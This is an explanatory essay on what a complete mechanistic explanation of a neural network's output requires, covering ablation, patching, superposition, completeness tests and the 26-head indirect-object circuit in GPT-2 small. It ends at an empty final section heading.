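# What a complete explanation of a neural network's output must include, and the role of distributed representations

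## What is being explained, and what parts does a network have?

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network's output names the internal parts that produced the output and describes what each part did. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such explanations, takes trained networks apart. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Even a small language model has more than a hundred parts on a coarse count and tens of thousands on a fine one, so any useful explanation leaves most of them out. An explanation is complete if it omits nothing that mattered to the output, but researchers have not settled on a single test for that. One reason is that networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so no short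 list of neurons contains it.

Much of the evidence concerns a single prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues it. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and here "Mary", the indirect object, should score highest. Researchers call this task indirect object identification.

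### One output or a behaviour, and compared with what

An explanation can address a single output on a single prompt, or a behaviour, meaning what the model does across a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues studied a behaviour. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and averaged their measurements over the set. A part that matters only for a handful of names may barely affect this average but still determine the output on a prompt that contains one of them.

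The question "why 'Mary'?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify an alternative to "Mary". To predict "Mary", the model has to continue in English, prefer a name to a pronoun, and pick the right name, and different parts may handle each of these. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) illustrates this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Explanations of "barking" alone usually point to the preceding word, "from", but "from" would suit "crying" or "walking" equally well. Asking "why 'barking' and not 'crying'?" helps identify the words that led the model to prefer "barking". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same kind of contrast to the indirect object task, with one token as the target and another as the foil.

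For the Mary and John sentence, the foil is "John". GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability goes to tokens that are neither name. An explanation of why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" doesn't have to account for those tokens. Explaining why it predicts "Mary" rather than "the" would require identifying other parts of the network.

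### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and keeps one such vector per token position as the computation proceeds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) writes the step, for a layer with one MLP, as

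$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

where $r^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a_h^{(\ell)}$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). "Reading" and "writing" are the field's shorthand for taking input from the stream and adding output to it.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position, it computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with a key vector from every position up to that point. Positions whose keys match the query more closely get more weight, and the weights add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, then applies a linear transformation to the average and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. So a head that puts nearly all of its weight on "Mary" at the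 final "to" can carry the name to the position where the model predicts the next token.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. The layer then adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

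Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 can therefore use the output of a head in layer 2 directly. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, represent the network as a graph in which each component is a node with an edge to every later component. The input to a node is the sum of the outputs of all the nodes with an edge into it. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers, which makes 156 components, and nodes for the input and the logits bring the total to 158. A head takes in its query, key and value separately, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes, and if each of these counts as its own edge, the graph has 32,491 edges. The nonlinear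 steps happen inside the nodes, so the graph shows where information can flow but not what a component does with it.

Researchers can choose nodes other than heads and MLP layers. A coarser graph has one node per layer. A finer one splits each head by token position, as Wang and colleagues did, or breaks the MLP layers into single neurons or learned features that stand in for them. Researchers can also specify connections instead of components.

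How well an account of a behaviour covers single outputs depends partly on the size of the parts it uses. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP layers, and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effect on the answer. The task-level set consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these selections. This set covered a median of 88.6% of the selection for a single prompt when the parts were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. A second way of estimating the effects gave a similar gap, 78.4% against 4.5%. An account of the behaviour in terms of neurons can therefore leave out nearly every neuron that the same procedure selects for any one output.

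A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes as the cause of a behaviour. Definitions vary. Wang and colleagues, who proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John task, select nodes, while *Seeing Through Circuits* defines a circuit as a set of edges. Hanna and colleagues require the smallest subgraph that preserves the model's behaviour, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that much of the field does not claim to have found the smallest one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the phrase "under specified interventions" in its definition. This qualification matters because a few heads cannot run without the rest of the network, so an experimenter has to decide what the rest should do during the test, and the result depends on that decision.

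### Ablation

Ablation means replacing a component's activation, the numbers it outputs on a given run, to remove the information in them. For example, a head's output at the final "to" may seem to carry the name "Mary". The crudest option, zero ablation, is to run the model on the sentence with that output set to zero and check whether it still ranks "Mary" above "John". Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant offset, in which case the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the name.

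Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, and the choice of set determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This average still reflects that a name belongs at this point, since that holds across the whole set, but it no longer favours "Mary". An average over ordinary task sentences would also have kept the information that a name is repeated, because one name occurs twice in all of them.

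An average activation can itself be a value that the network never produces. For example, Rai and colleagues describe activations that lie on a circle and have their mean at the centre. Resampling ablation avoids this by replacing the component's activation with its activation on one other prompt. In the running example, the head's output on the Alice, Bob and Carol sentence replaces its output on the Mary and John sentence, and the later components compute their outputs from the altered stream.

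### Patching, noising and denoising

Patching means copying an activation from one run into another, and resampling ablation is one use of it. Patching works best with two prompts that differ only in what is being studied. Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) swap the second "John" for "Mary", so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer becomes "John". Activations can then be copied from the clean run into the corrupted run, or the reverse.

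Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run. The experimenter runs the model on the clean sentence and saves the head's output, then runs it on the corrupted sentence and records the scores. The experimenter then runs the corrupted sentence again, replacing the head's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts back from "John" towards "Mary", the head's clean output was sufficient to restore the behaviour, at least in part.

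Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run. The experimenter saves the head's output on the corrupted sentence, where Mary gives the drink, and inserts it while the model processes the clean sentence. If the model no longer favors "Mary", the head's normal output was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two procedures are not symmetric, and each can miss parts that the other finds.

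Both detect only the parts whose output differs between the two prompts. In Zhang and Nanda's pair, a name occurs twice in each sentence, so a head that registers only that some name repeats gives the same output in both and isn't detected. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with an unrelated name such as "Bob", so no name repeats and patching would detect such a head. Neither pair reveals the parts that handle English grammar, because the grammar is the same in all the prompts. Patching can also target a single edge. In path patching, the experimenter lets the copied activation reach only one chosen later component, and everything else receives the original.

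### Logit difference

All of these experiments measure how far the model favours "Mary", usually by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the foil. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a logit of 16 and "John" a logit of 12 on the clean sentence. The difference of 4 makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable as "John", since $e^4 \approx 55$. (GPT-2 small's average difference over Wang and colleagues' sentences is 3.56.) A head that promotes names in general and adds 2 to both logits leaves the difference at 4, which is appropriate if the question is why the model favours "Mary" over "John".

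Now suppose that the corrupted sentence gives "Mary" 12.5 and "John" 15.5, a difference of −3, and that denoising one head moves the difference to −1.25. Zhang and Nanda rescale such results so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

$$\frac{-1.25 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{1.75}{7} = 0.25$$

The head restores a quarter of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this logit-based measure to probability because the logits are nearly a sum of what the components have written to the stream. The sum would be exact without layer normalisation, a final rescaling step. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

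They also warn of false positives, where a patch scores well only because it breaks the model. On the corrupted sentence the model strongly favours "John", so a patch that pushes all the logits towards equality improves the logit difference. In the example, the difference would go from −3 to 0, for a score of 3/7, or about 0.43. This is higher than the score of the head that did some of the actual work, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

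### Features, and how neurons carry them

Engineers build heads, layers and neurons into a network, and training then produces features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "John" having already occurred in the sentence. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats every named feature as a hypothesis about the variables a model uses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions of a feature without firmly adopting any. They generally think of features as directions in activation space. The activations of a layer's neurons are the coordinates of a point in that space, and the further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

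The simplest arrangement is a local code, with one neuron per feature. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted it with a distributed representation, in which many neurons represent each item and each neuron helps to represent many items. Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the options with coloured shapes. To represent four colours and four shapes, a network could use 16 neurons, one per combination; eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape; or four on-off neurons, whose 16 joint settings stand for the 16 combinations, just as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers. Whether a code is local or distributed depends on what one takes the features to be. The eight-neuron code is local if the features are "green" and "square", but distributed if the feature is "green square".

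Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. With two neurons, only two features can have directions at right angles to each other. A third feature's direction must partly overlap with the others, so when it is active, the others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were present in most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored more of them at overlapping angles.

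A representation can be distributed without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features whose directions initially lie along the axes of two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other. A neuron that responds to several features therefore does not prove that there is superposition.

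## What does it mean for an explanation to be complete?

Researchers use "complete" for several different properties of an explanation. One is that the contributions of the parts add up to the output. The others concern what happens when an experimenter removes parts of the network. An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another, so a claim of completeness means little unless it specifies which property was tested.

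### Contributions that add up to the output

Attribution methods give each input, such as a pixel or a word, a share of the credit for an output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, measure the output against a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information (a black image, for instance). An attribution satisfies their completeness axiom if the shares add up to the difference between the two outputs:

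$$\sum_{i} a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $a_i$ the share of input $i$. The literature on cost sharing has the same property under the name "efficiency", as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes.

Simple methods can fail this test. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives $x$ no credit, even though moving from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

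$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The shares then add up to the right total by the fundamental theorem of calculus. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the method to neurons inside the network.

Two attributions can add up to the same correct total but divide it differently. Suppose the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller number. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual ones in every possible order and averages the effects, which gives each input half the credit. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective"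 to prefer one. Several sets of further axioms single out integrated gradients, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Sundararajan and colleagues also want two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, however different they are inside. This is sensible if the question is which words mattered, but it means that a complete attribution over the words of a prompt contains no information about which attention heads contributed to the output.

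### Tests that remove parts

Wang and colleagues score a circuit by its average logit difference. Write $M$ for the whole model and $F(C)$ for the average when the experimenter keeps the circuit $C$ and mean-ablates every other node under study. The circuit is faithful, or sufficient for the behaviour, if

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small.}$$

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers compare the full output distributions or the task accuracy instead.

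The whole network is trivially sufficient, so researchers usually want something smaller. A minimal sufficient set is a set of parts that reproduces the behaviour and has no smaller subset that also does. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the set $S$ must satisfy $|F(M) - F(S)| \le \varepsilon$, and no proper subset of $S$ may do so. Such a set need not be the smallest sufficient set, because a different set with fewer parts may also work. Wang and colleagues' test of minimality is more lenient, because a part can pass even if it matters only after other parts are removed.

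Sufficiency alone lets an explanation leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit is faithful by itself, but they want an explanation to include both. Their remedy is knockout completeness, which means that the circuit and the model remain alike when the experimenter removes the same parts from both:

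$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

If $K$ is empty, this is the sufficiency test. If $K$ is all of $C$, it compares the model without its circuit to an empty circuit, which has no information about the names and should score about zero. The test also covers every subset in between, and a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample.

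Chen and colleagues follow earlier work in objecting that a small sample of subsets may give an unreliable score. They use removal completeness instead, under which the behaviour should disappear when the whole circuit is gone:

$$F(M \setminus C) \approx 0.$$

(Their measure is how far the output moves from the full model's, so a larger number is better.) This condition takes one ablation to test instead of millions, but it is weaker.

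In a toy model with three attention heads, head D detects that "John" occurs twice, and heads A and B each copy "Mary" to the final position. The logit difference is 4 if D and at least one of A and B are working, and 0 otherwise.

| Proposed circuit | $F(C)$ | $F(M \setminus C)$ | Largest knockout gap | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | removal |
| D, A | 4 | 0 | 4 | sufficiency, removal |
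| D, A, B | 4 | 0 | 0 | all three |

D alone passes the removal test because nothing works without it, although it can't perform the task. The circuit of D and A looks much better, and someone who ran only the two cheap tests would call it complete. It fails when $K$ is A: the circuit is down to D and scores 0, while the model still has D and B and scores 4. (If the model didn't need D at all, A alone would be sufficient and would fail the removal test, because B would keep the difference at 4.)

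The two minimal sufficient sets here are D with A and D with B. Neither is knockout complete, and the only knockout-complete set is not minimal. So sometimes no set is both minimal and knockout complete. Chen and colleagues prove a related result, that the smallest faithful circuit can differ from the smallest removal-complete one, depending on whether parts are alternatives or have to work together.

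Adding up contributions doesn't help to choose between these circuits. For the three heads, the Shapley–Shubik method gives 8/3 to D and 2/3 each to A and B, for a total of 4. The total is also 4 if D gets all of it and A and B get nothing.

### Parts that matter only in a damaged model

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, define completeness more broadly, in terms of individual parameters (the network's learned weights). A parameter is relevant to a behaviour if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. A complete circuit contains every relevant parameter. Head B in the toy model is relevant under this definition because changing its parameters affects the behaviour once A is ablated.

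Chang and Bergen argue that a complete circuit is also sufficient and necessary. It contains everything that could affect the behaviour, so it preserves the behaviour when run alone, and removing it leaves nothing that could produce the behaviour. Completeness is hard to check directly because a model with $n$ parameters has $2^n$ ablated versions, and Chang and Bergen were selecting among about 85 million parameters in GPT-2 small. They instead test sufficiency and necessity separately.

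Chang and Bergen studied bigram prediction, which means guessing the next token from the current one alone. They trained a mask that sets most of a model's weights to zero and keeps a subset that still makes bigram predictions. In GPT-2 small, keeping about 905,000 weights was enough for the surprisal of each token to correlate at 0.95 with its surprisal under true bigram statistics. Removing such subnetworks badly damaged the models' general language performance. Chang and Bergen call the subnetworks sufficient and necessary, but they mean sufficient for bigram predictions and necessary for next-token prediction in general. They don't claim completeness, since other weights might also be able to produce bigram predictions. This is acceptable for their purpose, which is to provide one well-understood subnetwork so that later researchers can add another circuit to it and see what the addition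 does.

A control experiment by Chang and Bergen shows that sufficiency alone establishes little. They kept the trained token embeddings and unembeddings (the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits) of Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and randomized all its other weights. Training a mask on this model still produced a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, against 0.987 in the properly trained model. Evidently, a search over enough weights can find a set that performs a simple task even in a network that never learned it. To argue that the trained models actually use the subnetworks found in them, Chang and Bergen rely on the ablation results and the subnetworks' structure.

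The broad definition, by contrast, can include too much. It treats a weight that matters only in a badly damaged version of the model as just as relevant as one that matters on every prompt, so a complete circuit under this definition could include most of the network.

### What else belongs in the explanation?

The parts considered for inclusion so far all help to produce "Mary", but a list of them omits how they are connected. In the toy model, D might change where A attends, by altering its query, or it might change the information that A copies. The list "D, A, B" is the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace such connections in GPT-2 small, and found that the heads that steer attention away from "John" act through the queries of the heads that copy the name. An explanation made of edges, the connections between parts, would include this.

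Some parts make the network's answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two heads, which they named negative name movers, that lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Ablating their direct effect raises the logit difference. They speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce the loss from its mistakes during training. A search that keeps only helpful parts will miss them, and the knockout test can miss them too. Suppose the toy model had two more heads, one adding 1 to the logit difference and the other subtracting 1. Leaving both out of the circuit would change none of the scores in the table, because their effects cancel in every comparison. They are still relevant by Chang and Bergen's definition, since removing either one alone changes the logit difference.

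Constant background signals, such as the information that a name belongs at this point in the sentence, are harder to classify. Mean ablation preserves them, so the circuit doesn't have to include the parts that supply them. Chang and Bergen set weights to zero, so their subnetworks have to produce any constant signal that later layers need. They left the embeddings and layer normalisation intact, however. Wang and colleagues left those and all the MLPs intact, so their circuit can be complete only with respect to attention heads. Whether the omission matters depends on the foil.

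Finally, a list of parts and their connections leaves out the algorithm they carry out. Wang and colleagues propose one in three steps: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that matching the model's outputs is not enough for such a proposal. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the model's activations layer by layer. An explanation that is faithful in this sense must include what each step computes and where in the network it happens.

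Two algorithms can give the same output on every input in a dataset but compute it differently. "Output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" give the same answer on all of Wang and colleagues' original sentences. To test whether the model depends on repetition, they inserted a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the difference stayed at 3.64, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. The drop is evidence against the purely grammatical rule. But the counting rule doesn't determine an answer when both names repeat, and the model still preferred "Mary" in most cases, so the three steps are also incomplete.

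### Does more detail make an explanation better?

Philosophers of science debated a version of this question before language models existed. *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton, 1981) describes an ideal text that would set out everything relevant to why an event happened, including the laws and mechanisms. Scientists hardly ever produce one. They say that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock next to it contains uranium, and leave out alpha decay and the workings of the counter. Railton counts this as explanatory because it reduces uncertainty about what the ideal text contains. He proposes a continuum between explanations and non-explanations instead of a sharp line. By this standard, "a few late heads copied the name" is a modest explanation of the output "Mary", and each further relevant detail improves it. However, Railton admits that he has no satisfactory account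 of the kind of information he has in mind, so there is no clear way to measure where an explanation falls on the continuum.

An explanation of a neural network's output has to do more than list every detail. Anyone can print out every weight and activation involved in GPT-2 small's answer, but that complete record would explain very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as the paradox of the field that researchers know everything about the network at the lowest level and still don't understand it.

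Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes the causes in the world from the text that describes them, both of which people call explanations. The text should include all and only the information relevant to the phenomenon. Critics have accused philosophers with such views of believing that more details are always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this and accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be too unwieldy to use. Mechanists, including Craver, reply more fully that relevance depends on a stated contrast. A detail improves the explanation only if it makes a difference to why one thing happened and not the other. In the running example, the contrast is "Mary" rather than "John".

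Leaving things out can also make an explanation logically stronger. "If these three heads are intact, the model prefers 'Mary'" is a stronger claim than the same sentence with fifty more heads in the condition, because it covers more cases. Omitting a head this way amounts to claiming that its state doesn't matter, which an experimenter can check.

The appeal to contrasts seems right, and it fits the use of logit differences well, but it doesn't settle how to treat head B, which makes no difference to whether the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John" while A is working. It also doesn't settle how detailed the explanation must be, since a head that makes a difference consists of weights that also make a difference. Finally, it provides no way to check that nothing relevant is missing. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, raises this last problem for mechanistic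 explanation in general and proposes simulating a mathematical model of the mechanism to see whether the known parameters suffice. Running a circuit with everything else ablated is a similar test, but in the toy model D and A would pass it without any sign that B exists.

### Completeness against simplicity

If omissions and clutter are both faults in an explanation, we need a way to trade them off. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a framework for choosing between rival explanations, based on explanatory virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science. The work was partly motivated by a case in which two teams gave apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same task, but the mechanisms they described contradicted each other.

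The virtue closest to completeness is accuracy, the probability of the observed data given the explanation. Against it stands simplicity, which they measure in three ways: the number of entities, the length of the description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They are wary of counting entities, because a very complex object and a very simple one both count as one. That is a real problem for circuits, where an entity might be a neuron or a whole MLP layer. They combine fit and simplicity in a score,

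$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $E$ is the explanation and $k$ is its complexity. A good explanation is "hard to vary", meaning that it sits at a local maximum of this score and no small edit improves it.

Naming one more of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in a circuit takes about 7.2 bits. If $k$ is description length, the extra head is worth including only if it makes the observed data at least 144 times as probable. That is a large improvement to require when explaining one output on one prompt, but for a behaviour across 1,000 independent prompts, an improvement of about 0.5% on each is enough. On this measure, an explanation of a behaviour can include many small contributors that an explanation of a single output should leave out.

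Whether the score favours including head B depends on what counts as data. If the observations all come from the intact toy model, mentioning B adds bits to the explanation without making any observation more probable, so leaving B out gives a better score. If they include runs with A ablated, an explanation without B wrongly predicts that the model will fail on those runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework also includes a virtue called fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data collected later. An explanation without B would do well on that measure until someone collected data with A ablated.

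## How complete is the best-studied circuit in a language model?

GPT-2 small has heads like head B in the toy model, which matters only once head A is removed. Wang and colleagues found them in 2022 while studying how the model completes the Mary and John sentence. Their explanation, a circuit of 26 attention heads, was as far as they knew the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model. The three criteria they devised to check it (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) are still used, for example in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) calls the task the canonical interpretability benchmark for GPT-2 small. The circuit does well on the easier tests but fails the hardest one.

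### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used path patching, copying in activations from the sentences about three unrelated names, to find the heads that affect the logits directly. A few heads in the last layers had large effects. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the early layers, and sorted the heads they found into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

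| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | copies information about the preceding "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and signals its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attends to "went" and gives the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
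| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | promotes "Mary" mainly when the name movers are disabled |

The model detects the repeated name in two ways. The duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The previous token heads mark "went" as the token that follows the first "John", and the induction heads use that mark to attend from the second "John" to "went".

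The S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) bring this information to the final "to", where the model predicts a name. On average they put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the name movers, which then put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

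The S-inhibition heads carry two signals: which name occurred twice, and where its first occurrence was. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, such as ones with the two names in swapped positions. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is an unrelated one. So position matters more than identity. With both signals inverted, the measured difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, which means that the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

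A few heads can therefore determine the answer, and He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured how few are enough. They ran GPT-2 small on one sentence and replaced some heads' outputs at the final position with those from a sentence in which the other name was repeated. Replacing three heads made the model prefer the second sentence's answer more than 90% of the time, and no single head or pair among all 144 could do this. In five models with the same architecture but different training runs, two heads were enough. This doesn't show that the other 23 heads in the circuit are unnecessary, because the rest of the network was left running and the three heads only had to redirect a computation that other heads carried out.

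### The circuit alone, and the model without its name movers

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test is more demanding because it mean-ablates every head outside the circuit. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

That figure is an average, and the model's own performance varies a lot between prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 sentences with eight different objects and found that GPT-2 small failed on 93% of those in which the object was "the keys" and 7.5% of the rest. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% across five samples of sentences. They counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the right name, so many of these failures may be cases where the model preferred some other word to both names, which a logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would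 not show. Still, a circuit can reproduce the average without reproducing the model's behavior on each kind of sentence.

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three in the full model. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with those three heads knocked out and found that other heads now had large direct effects on the output. They chose the eight strongest that didn't already belong to another class and called them backup name movers.

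The boundary of this class is somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at an effect of 2%, and report that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Of the eight heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later ranked heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed, and these eight generally ranked well above the others.

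*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) uses knockouts of whole groups to show that how much the backups matter depends on the name movers. On one sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, compared with the 0.813 expected if the effects were independent. Testing only one group at a time would therefore miss more than half of the joint effect.

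Besides the backups, the negative name movers help the model cope with losing its name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied negative name mover 10.7 on ordinary text and found that it mainly responds when earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared, by attending to that token and lowering its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it would lower the score of a second "love". This explains why it works against "Mary", which the name movers have just promoted. Without the name movers, it has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the later heads' compensation on this task to the two negative name movers. Erramilli's measurements fit this explanation. Averaged over eight sentence forms, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers were present. When the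 name movers were absent, removing the negative heads as well left the logit difference only 0.14 above that of the intact model.

The name "backup" may suggest too sharp a change. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened the signal from two name movers in steps instead of deleting it. Where they could measure a clear response, later heads compensated in proportion to the change, with no threshold at which they switched on. Four of the eight backups responded this way. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without it.

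### Looking for knockouts that separate the circuit from the model

Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in the circuit, then tested its completeness with knockouts. They knocked out the same set of heads, $K$, in both the circuit and the model. The incompleteness score is the gap between the two resulting logit differences. They couldn't try every set $K$, so they chose sets in three ways.

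They first drew ten sets at random, and then removed one class of heads at a time. Removing a class is a sensible way to look for missing backups, because a circuit that lacks them fails when the class is removed, while the full model keeps working. All the scores were small, so these tests alone would have suggested that the circuit was complete.

For the third method, they built $K$ one head at a time, at each step adding whichever of a few randomly chosen candidates gave the largest incompleteness score. This greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets they list contain only four to seven heads. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and the others are similar mixtures of classes, so they don't point to any particular missing mechanism. Since the definition requires the score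 to be small for every $K$, one such set is enough to show that the circuit is incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler, "naive" circuit of 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has no backups and no negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so the naive circuit did better on the faithfulness test. One likely reason is that leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference. Without them, the full circuit reaches 4.07, which is higher than the model itself.

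Under random and class-wise knockouts, the naive circuit fails where the model continues to perform well. This is the best evidence that the extra 13 heads belong in the explanation, and that faithfulness alone would have led to the wrong choice. The extra heads make the circuit robust to the knockouts a person would think of trying, but a greedy search for the worst knockouts gave both circuits similarly large incompleteness scores.

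### Does every head earn its place?

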